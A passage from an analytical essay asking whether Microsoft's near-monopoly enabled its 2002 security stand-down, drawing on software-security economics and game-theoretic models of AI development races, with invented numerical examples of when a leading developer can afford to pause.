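| Office and related products | 8,328 | 6,440 |
| Servers and programming tools | 5,632 | 1,409 |

Microsoft's other product groups, including its internet service and the Xbox, all lost money. The company also had $1,420 million of costs and accounting adjustments that it did not assign to any group.

If the server group had been an independent company and had carried a fifth of those unassigned costs, in line with its share of revenue, its operating income would have been about $1.1 billion. Paying the whole $100 million for the Windows stand-down would have taken 9% of that, and the $200 million for the first year of Trustworthy Computing would have taken 18%. If its costs had stayed the same, the company would have had to lose a fifth of its revenue before its profit disappeared. The licence figures show no loss close to that size.

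On these numbers, an independent server company could have afforded a two-month halt, but the estimate overstates how easily. Microsoft warned that its product groups shared costs, and the server system shared much of its code with desktop Windows, so an independent company would have had to pay for all of that code itself. It would also have lacked most of Microsoft's cash. And it might have sold less without the desktop monopoly, which European regulators were then accusing Microsoft of using to win server customers. The desktop business clearly made the halt easier to pay for, but the accounts don't show that a server company without one would have been unable to afford it.

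The other reading is that Microsoft stopped work to keep its server customers, who could leave and in some cases were threatening to, and that its near-monopoly on the desktop only made the decision easier. The timing fits. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reports that in late September and early October 2001 the Windows division reviewed its security programmes and held conference calls with important customers around the world. The .NET team, whose product had yet to win its customers, stopped work before the end of that year, and the Windows division followed in February 2002.

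The order of the halts is weaker evidence than it first appears that Microsoft worried mainly about customers who could leave. That worry would explain why it reviewed its unfinished server system in early 2002 and hardened desktop Windows thoroughly only in 2004. But the release schedule would have produced the same order, because Windows XP had just gone on sale and the server system was due out next. Fear of losing server customers also doesn't easily explain why the Office team stopped for a month or two in 2002, since Office customers were nearly as captive as those of desktop Windows. Worms damaged Microsoft's reputation with every kind of customer at once, so the company's reasons are hard to separate.

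The two readings are compatible, because one concerns how Microsoft could pay for the stand-down and the other why it wanted one, but they have different implications for other firms. If Microsoft could not have stopped without its desktop profits, a firm in a competitive market can't do the same without a similar source of money. If competition was the motive, such a firm may have more reason to stop than Microsoft did, and needs only enough money to cover the pause.

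### An early version of the argument, and its critics

In September 2003, Daniel Geer and six other security specialists put forward the idea that monopoly let Microsoft delay its products. Their paper, *CyberInsecurity*, mainly argued that because nearly all PCs ran Windows, nearly all had the same flaws, and one worm could spread through most of them in a cascade. They compared this to a farm with a single crop. In their view, the complexity that Microsoft had built in to keep its customers also created more flaws. They proposed, among other things, that no operating system should run more than half the computers in a critical industry.

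Geer and his colleagues noticed that Microsoft had recently begun to delay products for security reasons. They took this as an admission of monopoly power, because "they and they alone no longer need to ship on time". They also suspected that the new annual contracts were part of the reason. But they didn't compare Microsoft with other companies to support "they alone", and the main product Microsoft had delayed by then was its server system, where its position was weakest.

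The paper's own account of the years before 2002 also complicates the argument. According to the paper, Microsoft used to release software as early as possible because its dominance meant that within days too many people were using a new product for anyone to dislodge it. If so, the same monopoly had rewarded early releases before it allowed Microsoft to delay them, so it cannot explain why the company changed. Another explanation in the paper is that the flaws had become a greater threat to Microsoft than late revenue, which could be true of a company with any market share.

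Replies to the report dealt mostly with the danger from worms. Dan Woolley of Computer Associates, a software company that worked closely with Microsoft, told Datamation that the report was "bull" and that some of its authors competed with Microsoft. He said attackers would always choose the most common target, and that he saw no other software maker working as hard to fix its products. Chris Belthoff of the antivirus company Sophos thought the authors did have an agenda, but a legitimate one. The trade group that published the report had long opposed Microsoft. Geer's employer, the security firm @Stake, disowned the report and parted with him, and said Microsoft had played no part. By 2006 eWeek considered the report prescient in many ways.

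Woolley meant to defend Microsoft, but his remark that no other company was doing as much fits Geer's argument too. Microsoft may have done more because it alone could afford to, or because it suffered the most attacks.

### No smaller Microsoft to compare

Choosing between these explanations would require comparing Microsoft with a company that had the same flawed code and faced the same worms but earned nothing from the desktop, and no such company existed. Microsoft's server share rose in 2002, but it might have risen further if the new system had arrived on time. Desktop customers stayed, but they had no alternative, so their staying doesn't show how many customers a firm with more competition would have lost.

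Even a break-up of Microsoft would not have provided the comparison. In June 2000 the trial judge ordered the company to split into an operating system company and an applications company, but the appeals court threw out the order a year later. If the order had stood, the operating system company would have owned both desktop Windows and the server system, and could have used profits from one to pay for a halt in the other. Geer and his colleagues thought that such a split would have replaced one monopoly with two.

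## What economics says about monopoly, quality and delay

Economists can use models to compare firms that differ only in market power, a comparison that history doesn't offer. These models help explain how a firm with captive customers can lose less money by pausing development but also have less reason to pause, since it earns little from improving a product that people will buy anyway.

### What the marginal customer will pay

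In 1975 the economist Michael Spence analyzed how a monopolist chooses the quality of its product as well as the price. The result depends on the *marginal customer*, the one who is only just willing to buy. If better security is worth $10 to this customer and $100 to others, a firm that charges everyone the same price can add only $10 without losing sales. How much its keener customers value security therefore can't be inferred from its prices and sales. Spence pointed out that a regulator who wanted to correct the monopolist's choice of quality would need to know the average value of quality to all customers, which can't be observed in the market.

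Ellison, in *Monopoly*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, puts this into two equations. Rank customers from 0 to 1 by how much they value the product, and call a customer's rank θ. Let s be the level of security, v(s, θ) the most that a customer of rank θ would pay, and c(s) the cost of serving one customer. A firm that sells to a share q of customers sells to those ranked above 1 − q, so the marginal customer has rank 1 − q. The monopolist adds security until

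**∂v/∂s (s, 1 − q) = c′(s)**

The left side is what the marginal customer would pay for a little more security, and the right side is what it costs per customer. A planner who wanted the greatest total benefit would use the average over everyone served:

**(1/q) ∫ ∂v/∂s (s, θ) dθ = c′(s)**, with the integral running from 1 − q to 1.

Software differs in that reviewing code costs the same however many copies the firm sells. Both left sides must therefore be multiplied by q, and the right sides become the cost of a little more security for the whole product. The monopolist still considers the marginal customer, while the planner considers the average one.

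Suppose a software monopolist has a million potential customers, half of them households and half businesses. Without a security review, a household would pay up to $200 for the product and a business up to $300. The firm does best by selling to everyone at $200, which brings in $200 million, compared with $150 million from selling only to businesses at $300. The review would cost $30 million. The table shows three cases in which the review's total value to customers is the same but is split differently between households and businesses.

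| Who gains most | Value to each household | Value to each business | Total value | Extra revenue for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | $10 | $100 | $55 million | $10 million |
| Both equally | $55 | $55 | $55 million | $55 million |
| Households | $100 | $10 | $55 million | $100 million |

When businesses gain most, the monopolist turns down a review that is worth $25 million more than it costs. When businesses and households gain equally, the monopolist collects the full value and carries out the review. When households gain most, it would pay up to $100 million for work that customers value at $55 million.

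A monopolist may also supply more security because it serves fewer people. If businesses would pay $500 for the unreviewed product, the firm would sell only to them. In the first case it could then charge each of them $100 more for the reviewed version, take in an extra $50 million and profit from the review. Ellison notes that these two distortions often work in opposite directions.

The first case is probably closest to Windows, since a worm could cost a business far more than a household. But Microsoft sold to businesses under separate volume contracts, which let it charge them more and recover more of the value of security. The model compares a monopolist with an ideal planner, not with a competing firm. A competing firm also has to set its price and quality to suit the customers closest to leaving, so a monopolist's neglect of security doesn't prove that a competitor would do better.

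### Why delay costs a monopolist little

The theory of innovation deals more directly with delay. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of work on competition and innovation, starts from an argument Kenneth Arrow made in 1962. A monopolist that innovates replaces the profit from its old technology with a larger one, so it gains only the difference. A firm in a competitive industry has little or no profit to give up, so it gains all or nearly all of the profit from the innovation. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

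Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from its current product and would earn $130 million from the next version. Delaying that version by two months costs it two months of the extra $30 million, or $5 million. A newcomer that could make the old product obsolete and earn the same $130 million would lose nearly $22 million from the same delay.

The replacement effect also reduces the reward for security work. Sales of a safer Windows would mostly have replaced sales of the less safe version, so Microsoft could expect only a small increase in profit from captive customers. For the same reason, a two-month halt costs little but also brings little commercial benefit.

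Arrow analysed inventions that cut production costs, and assumed that nobody could challenge the monopolist with either the old technology or the new one. Gilbert warns that his result doesn't carry over directly to new products. A competing firm with a distinctive product also has profits to lose when it replaces that product, and a monopolist can sometimes earn more by selling the old and new versions side by side to different customers. Competition is more likely to give the stronger incentive to innovate when firms compete intensely over the old product and the new one makes it obsolete. Windows Server 2003 did not make its predecessor obsolete, so the replacement effect is only a rough guide to what its delay cost.

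Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert found that monopoly made progress slower than would be best for the economy, while competition for patents could make it too fast if the economy had enough resources. Therefore, neither a competitor's reluctance to pause nor a monopolist's willingness to do so proves whether a pause would benefit society.

### The monopolist with something to lose

A monopolist can delay without losing much only while no rival is ready to take its place. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist and a newcomer competing to patent a new technology. If the newcomer wins, the two firms compete and prices fall, so together they earn less than the monopolist would have earned by winning the patent and keeping the market to itself. The monopolist therefore has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain.

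In the example above, suppose that a rival with the new technology would earn $50 million a year and push the old monopolist's profit down to $40 million. The monopolist would earn $130 million a year if it won, so coming second would reduce its profit by $90 million a year. It should be willing to outspend the rival, which would gain only $50 million a year by winning.

This changes the cost of a delay. A two-month delay costs the monopolist $5 million in postponed profit. If it also lets the rival enter the market, and the monopolist needs three years to win its position back, the loss is $270 million. Even a 2% chance of that would roughly double the expected cost of the delay. The chance was close to zero on the desktop in 2002, because any new rival was years away.

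Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on strong assumptions, which Gilbert lists in his survey. Whoever spends most must be nearly certain to win the patent, the patent must be the only way into the market, and the monopolist must face no competition in the old technology. Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that the result also assumes nobody can sell the patent afterwards. If the winner can sell it, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race.

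In Jennifer Reinganum's model, spending more on research improves a firm's chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. She found that the monopolist invests less than its challenger if the invention is good enough to make the old technology irrelevant. This is because, while the challenger seems unlikely to succeed soon, inventing sooner would mostly replace profits the monopolist already earns. The result can reverse if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. Gilbert reports plausible numerical examples in which the monopolist then invests more than twice as much as the challenger.

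Whether a dominant firm can safely pause development depends on how likely a rival is to arrive during the pause, and on how much of the old product's profit would survive if one did. Market share alone doesn't determine either. A firm with 90% of a market and a strong challenger may risk losing more from a two-month delay than a firm with 50% and no close challenger.

### Switching costs and shipping first

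Firms with many competitors can also have customers who find it hard to leave. Suppose that changing systems would cost a company with 1,000 PCs $500 per machine, or $500,000 in all. If a rival already offers features worth $10 a month on each machine, a two-month wait costs the company $20,000. Switching would make sense only if the company expected to wait more than four years. A firm with many competitors could therefore survive a short stop if its customers had built enough around its product to make switching expensive.

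Customers who would find it costly to switch suppliers are very valuable to the firm that has them. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, cites a standard result that the value of a firm's customer base should equal the total cost to those customers of switching to a competitor. This is why firms fight so hard for customers who haven't yet chosen. The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, who developed much of the theory of switching costs, describe a choice between harvesting and investing. A firm can harvest by charging its existing customers more or giving them less, or invest by offering new customers a bargain in the hope of profiting from them later. A firm that pauses development risks little if most customers are already tied to it. In a young market, where many people are choosing for the first time, it may lose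 years of income from customers who choose a rival and then find it hard to leave.

Anderson used this reasoning to explain why software was so insecure. Because copying is cheap, network effects are strong and switching is expensive, software markets tend toward one dominant firm, so reaching customers early is extremely important. Anderson thought this explained what people called the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considered the philosophy perfectly rational in many such markets, not a moral failing by Bill Gates.

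A platform owner has a further reason to neglect security while the market is contested. It needs other firms to write programs for its system, and strict security makes their work harder. According to Anderson, this is why Windows 95 and 98 had little security, and why programmers could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT, Microsoft's system for business users. The platform owner can also leave most of the support costs to users, because it needs programmers more urgently.

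Anderson finished the paper just after 11 September 2001, a few months before the Windows stand-down. His argument fits the desktop market fairly well. Once Microsoft had won that market, it had less to gain from haste and could take time for repairs. His argument explains little about why the company would do so, and the same is true of the similar argument in *CyberInsecurity*.

The .NET halt is harder to reconcile with Anderson's argument, since he expected a firm whose platform still needed users to ship it first and secure it later. One likely reason for the halt is that the worms had changed what customers wanted, and a platform can't win users early if they are afraid to adopt it.

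### Whether rivals make firms fix flaws faster

The theories do not settle whether competition improves or worsens security on balance. They disagree partly because a firm can improve software either before release, by finding more flaws, or afterwards, by issuing patches. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models both choices. In the model, a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When there are two competitors, the one whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm spends more on patching it, and customers benefit from having it sooner.

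If that model is right, competition makes firms less likely to stand down before a release but improves their repairs afterward. Fast patching by competing firms would then be poor evidence that they are willing to stand down.

Most of the empirical evidence concerns patching. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, collected data on how long software vendors took to fix known vulnerabilities. They separated two reasons other firms might lead a vendor to patch sooner. Users could compare its speed with that of its competitors, and another firm with the same flaw could patch first, which would reveal the flaw to attackers.

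Competition for users led vendors to release patches an estimated 52 days sooner on average, and the threat of disclosure about 24 days sooner. A vendor with 10% higher sales of the product released its patch about 2.5 days sooner, perhaps because the same repair protected more revenue. If that relationship held over a wide range, a vendor without competitors would need about seven times the sales to release patches as quickly as one with competitors. Microsoft's desktop business had few competitors but enormous sales, so the two effects would have partly cancelled out.

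Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*. They again found that vendors patched faster when more of their direct competitors had the same flaw, and also when the flaw affected firms in other markets. Customers switching between firms can't explain the second finding, because the firms' products do different jobs. It suggests that some of the pressure to repair software comes from shared code and the risk of disclosure, and a monopolist may face that pressure too.

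The data covered 2000 to 2003, a period that includes the stand-down. But a quick patch may be a poor one. Patching speed also doesn't show how many flaws a product had at release, or whether a vendor would delay a whole product to look for unreported flaws.

A later study of web browsers came to a more mixed conclusion. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, modelled firms that give their product away and earn a fixed amount from each user, for instance through advertising. Some users are loyal and stay whatever happens, while the others divide themselves among the firms in proportion to how secure each product is. With n otherwise identical firms, each chooses the security level

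**s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]**

Here B is the share of users who are loyal, a is the income from each user, and φ measures how expensive security is. A monopolist invests nothing, because its users have no alternative and better security brings in no more of them. Each firm invests the most when there are two. Investment per firm falls to 94% of the two-firm level with three firms, 80% with five and 60% with ten, because each firm has a smaller share of users to win. Loyalty reduces investment however many firms compete. If half of all users are loyal, each firm invests 71% of what it would if none were.

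The formula gives a monopolist zero because it assumes that users pay nothing and can't do without a browser. A seller of paid software could charge more for better security, as in Spence's model, so the formula shouldn't be applied directly to Windows. But it does show that going from one firm to two can matter far more than going from two to ten.

Jo then examined 586 browser vulnerabilities that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016. Vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, but a very dominant position weakened that effect. With the number of firms held constant, more dominant vendors patched more slowly. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), used patches from 2009 to 2018 and reached a similar conclusion. Browsers are free and fairly easy to replace, so they make a demanding test of whether rivalry alone improves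 security. The results suggest that a few strong competitors may improve security more than either one dominant firm or many small ones.

### What to expect of sheltered and exposed firms

The easiest way to apply these theories to a particular firm is to compare the customers it would lose by stopping with those it would lose by carrying on. In the invented example at the start, each 1% of customers was worth $150 million over three years. The sheltered firm's two-month stop cost $300 million, so it would pay for itself if it prevented a security failure that would drive away 2% of customers. The exposed firm's stop cost $3,330 million, so it would have to prevent the loss of about 22% to break even.

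The sheltered firm needs a much smaller benefit to justify a stop, but it is also less likely to get it, because customers who can't easily leave over a late release can't easily leave over a worm either. If only 1% would leave after a serious attack, the firm can afford the stop but has no commercial reason to make it. The exposed firm might lose 20% of its customers during a stop and 30% after a serious attack. If it expected that attack and could prevent it by stopping, the stop would be worthwhile, provided the firm had enough money to get through it.

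The theory therefore predicts that a firm in Microsoft's position could afford a short halt but would see little reason for one until attacks threatened business it could lose. The halts in .NET and Windows server software fit this prediction better than the Office team's halt does. Single-product models leave out the reputation that all Microsoft's products shared.

In theory, a firm without a monopoly could also stop. Switching costs may hold its customers for two months, and an obvious security failure may give it a stronger reason to stop than a monopolist would have. But customers notice a late release at once and can rarely judge how secure a product is. Anderson compares software to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad, so sellers of good cars can't get a fair price and withdraw, leaving the bad cars. Until an attack reveals a product's flaws, a firm with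 competitors may lose more customers by being late than by being insecure.

Neither a monopolist nor a competitive firm has much commercial reason to prevent damage to people who aren't its customers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily spend $100 to protect themselves from viruses but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. If customers won't pay to protect outsiders, making it easier for them to switch suppliers won't make suppliers protect outsiders. A firm will stop work for the sake of outsiders only if the law makes it pay for the damage, it has agreed with others to stop, or its managers are willing to give up profit.

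## Models of a technology race: when a lead pays for safety

A dominant firm loses little by pausing while no rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses this idea mathematically in a well-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each is tempted to skip safety precautions to get there sooner.

The model has n teams. Each team has a capability c, which covers its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's own level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

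A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. For a company that cares only about profit, e can be the share of the winner's profit that the loser misses out on. A winner-take-all market has e = 1, and a market in which coming second costs a tenth of sales has e = 0.1.

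The last variable, μ, sets how much capability matters compared with precautions. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is high, teams usually differ so much that skipping precautions rarely changes the order in which they finish. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, so the one that skips the most precautions wins.

### What raises the risk

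In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains the difference, se, each time the cut turns a loss into a win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain, εse/μ, equals the added risk, ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

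Armstrong and colleagues solved two other cases in a similar way. In all three, safety can't exceed 1.

| What each team knows | Safety of the winning team |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the winner's lead over the second team |

The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas. It starts with two teams in a winner-take-all race with μ = 2 and changes one thing at a time.

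| Race | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ of 1 instead of 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity and a higher μ never increase the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

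Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own capability or their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) later took a more favourable view of openness in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, finding that public information is less risky than private information unless even a small lead is likely to decide the race. In their model, states compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close.

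### How the leader's safety depends on its lead

The case in which every team knows every capability bears most directly on Microsoft. Suppose the leader chooses safety s and has a lead of Δ. To finish first, the second team must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team receives s(1 − e). Overtaking pays only if

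**s − Δ > s(1 − e)**, which simplifies to **s > Δ/e**.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

If taking every precaution would require six months, a three-month lead is a Δ of 0.5. In a winner-take-all race, the leader takes three months of precautions, the length of its lead. If the runner-up still gets half the prize, the leader can take all six months and still finish first. The second team could win only by skipping more than half the precautions, and it does at least as well by taking every precaution and coming second.

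In this model, a monopolist takes every precaution because it has no rival team, so it loses nothing by delaying and would lose everything in a disaster. But a firm with rivals also takes every precaution once its lead reaches e. The model therefore supports the claim that a monopoly is enough to let a firm stop for safety, but contradicts the claim that only a monopolist can. In 2002, Microsoft had a lead of at least a few years on the desktop, and the stand-down used up two months of it. It had no such lead in servers, where it relied more on customers being slow to leave.

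The e in this formula is the second team's, so a leader can pause more safely if its rival doesn't much mind coming second, however much the leader would hate to lose.

### An invented example: three months ahead

The figures here are invented for this example. A developer is three months ahead of its only rival. If it releases its next AI model without pausing, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that destroys both companies' income. Each month of pausing lowers that chance by five percentage points, so a six-month pause removes it. The rival takes no precautions, so it can't speed up by dropping them, and its model carries the full 30% risk. As in Armstrong's model of the race, only the first AI model finished can cause the disaster.

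The company that finishes first earns $100 billion. The second earns nothing if the winner takes all, or $90 billion if coming second costs a tenth of sales. The table shows what the leading developer earns on average.

| Length of pause | Position afterwards | Winner takes all, $ billion | Second place earns $90 billion, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months ahead | 70 | 70 |
| Two weeks | 2½ months ahead | 72.5 | 72.5 |
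| Two months | 1 month ahead | 80 | 80 |
| Six months | 3 months behind | 0 | 63 |

The two shorter pauses are worthwhile in both markets, because the developer still finishes first and its model is safer. With the six-month pause, the rival's riskier model arrives first, so nobody is safer and the developer loses money in either market. It loses all its expected earnings if the winner takes all, but only a tenth of them if second place is worth having.

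These results assume that a one-month lead is certain to hold. Suppose instead that after a two-month pause the rival has a 20% chance of finishing first. If the winner takes all, the pause is then worth $64 billion, which is less than the value of not pausing. In the shared market it is worth $76.6 billion, which is still more than the value of not pausing. Pausing becomes the worse choice once the rival's chance of overtaking exceeds 12.5% in the winner-take-all market or 59% in the shared one.

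A rival that believed the risk figures might choose not to overtake a leader that pauses for the full six months. Waiting would safely earn the rival $90 billion in the shared market, while finishing first would earn it at most $85 billion, because it would have time for less than three months of precautions. So it should wait, which would make the leader's six-month pause worth $100 billion. But a rival that put the initial risk at 3% would expect at least $97 billion from finishing first, and would overtake. Whether the leader can afford a long pause may therefore depend on whether rivals agree about the danger. In a winner-take-all market, even a worried rival would overtake, since waiting would earn it nothing.

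### Whether there is only one prize

The model's race has a finish line and happens once, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, thought that AI companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They also noted that latecomers have advantages, such as learning from the leader's research and facing clearer regulation. If coming first brings little benefit, companies have less reason to cut corners. They added that in a continuing race, the larger a front-runner's lead, the less incentive it has to trade safety for speed, which agrees with Armstrong's formula.

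Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make competing companies more likely to develop AI responsibly:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- A company loses little if it is careful and others are not.
- A company gains little by rushing while others are careful.
- They all lose a lot if everyone rushes.

High switching costs can help with the third and fourth conditions, because a rival that rushes wins fewer of a careful company's customers. They help less in a young market.

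In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models AI development as something between a lottery and a winner-take-all race. A lead improves a developer's chance of winning the main prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of lead multiplies the developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. The main prize is half the industry's value, and the developers share the other half equally.

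Gan's formula gives a developer three months ahead of two equal rivals a 38.5% chance of winning the prize. A two-month pause would lower that to 35.0%, and a six-month pause to 28.5%. The developer's expected value would fall by about 1% with a two-week pause, 5% with a two-month pause and 14% with a six-month pause, before counting any benefit from safety or the cost of receiving the money later.

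Even so, Gan's three developers race, spending 18 months on a stage of development that would last 69 if they set a common pace to maximise joint profit. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common pace, 0.25 points is enough. Competition accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points. Another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 0.25 is the cost of receiving money later.

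The 8.3 figure depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan set the strength of the contest to make the developers race at an assumed speed, so the model can't show how much real markets reward a lead. The model also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. With a 25% chance, the required reduction falls from 8.3 points to 1.7.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) compares competition with monopoly more directly. In its model, firms earn profits throughout, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm improves its technology. The risk of disaster ends when development stops. A monopolist stops when the proportional gain in profits from a further improvement would be smaller than the chance of losing them all. Two competing firms go at least as far as a monopolist, and may go further, partly because each can take sales from the other.

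How much further competitors may go than a monopolist depends on the market. In one example, firms use technology to cut production costs. The monopolist stops at a technology level of 0.511 and the competitors at no more than 0.588, which is 15% higher. In another, firms divide a prize according to their relative technology. With one set of the values that Fudenberg and Koh plot, the monopolist stops at about 1.9 and the competitors may go as far as 3.5. In both examples, competitors who can see each other also stop, though possibly later than the monopolist.

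In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that adding firms shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect building the AI to leave them worse off. Each firm reasons that a disaster caused by a rival would ruin it anyway, so it tries to win.

### Who pays for an accident

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong's model gives every team the same payoff of 0 after a disaster. A firm therefore loses nothing extra if its own AI causes the disaster, which weakens the case for pausing when a careless rival would cause one anyway. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that shared ruin does not affect either side's decision to move first, and that making each side bear a private loss would restore the value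 of waiting.

In other models, the loss from an accident falls on the player who took the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) treats the risk as personal to the player who ignores safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), firms also earn income in every round, shared according to their speed, but risk-takers lose all their benefits in a disaster. The game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) lets unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast, but they risk losing everything they have earned, including the prize.

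If an accident ruins only the company that causes it, the longest pause, six months, becomes the best choice in the invented example's shared market, even though it turns a three-month lead into a three-month deficit. That pause is worth $93 billion, because there is a 70% chance that the rival avoids an accident and leaves the developer $90 billion, and a 30% chance that the rival ruins itself and leaves the developer $100 billion. In a winner-take-all market, the six-month pause is worth only $30 billion, so the two-month pause remains better.

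Microsoft's position in 2002 resembled this version more than Armstrong's, because the worms of 2001 had hurt Microsoft but not Apache. Askell and colleagues suggest that industries such as pharmaceuticals avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, lawsuits and customers make companies pay for unsafe products. But they also note that a company can't pay more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost far more.

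### Whether safety always costs speed

In Armstrong's model, a team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows the team down. This fits a halt like Microsoft's, in which engineers reviewing old code could not write new features. But careless work can also cause delay. Microsoft had to discard years of work on Longhorn because faults in the code took so long to trace. Askell and colleagues assume only that money spent on safety speeds development less than the same money spent elsewhere, so safety spending may still speed it somewhat.

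How much a developer loses by slowing down also depends on what happens during the slowdown. In Gan's model, a developer that cuts the share of its computing power devoted to new capabilities from 50% to 25% finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is fairly short because its total computing power keeps growing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that researchers can use each generation of AI to improve safety. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to use each generation before the next replaces it. A slower team can therefore learn things about safety that a hurried team would not have learned by the time it reached the same level of capability.

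When safety becomes easier to achieve, products don't always become safer to the same degree, because companies may respond by taking more risk. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept their old pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and find that this kind of response can cancel the benefit of a safety improvement altogether.

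### What rivals do when the leader slows

A lead lets a firm be careful, but it may make the firm behind more reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a weak or only moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile follower cuts corners on safety while it is behind, so the danger falls if it catches up. Similarly, human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose unsafe development more often when they were losing. Players in an experiment are only rough stand-ins for companies, but both results suggest that letting a rival catch up during a pause could make it more careful.

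Economists disagree about how much rivals would slow down if one developer did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow if one company convincingly commits to slowing, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, rivals slow only partly. If one of three developers almost stops work on new capabilities, the other two cut that work from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it falls to 6% if all three slow together.

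In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a leader can pause and later resume. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible pace of AI development. The danger grows with the gap between the most advanced AI and the level that safety research can handle. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, a number that summarises how dangerous continued racing would be.

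| Effective hazard | What the two firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or keeping pace with safety research |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace, but not permanent racing |

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. If the rival never slows, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout. Slowing alone costs it about 1.5% of its earnings, a loss that a healthy firm could easily afford but has no commercial reason to accept. Above the upper threshold, a short slowdown is more profitable than racing throughout, even if the rival never slows.

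A shared slower pace is harder to maintain when companies can hide their progress. If a company releases its models long after developing them, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, this can make the slower pace impossible to maintain unless the danger is high enough to discourage cheating. The teams in Armstrong's model were safest when they knew nothing about one another, but they chose their level of safety only once and could not react to rivals. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside companies to track models before release, so that a rival would find out sooner if a company broke its promise to slow down.

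## Firms without a monopoly that stopped work to fix their products

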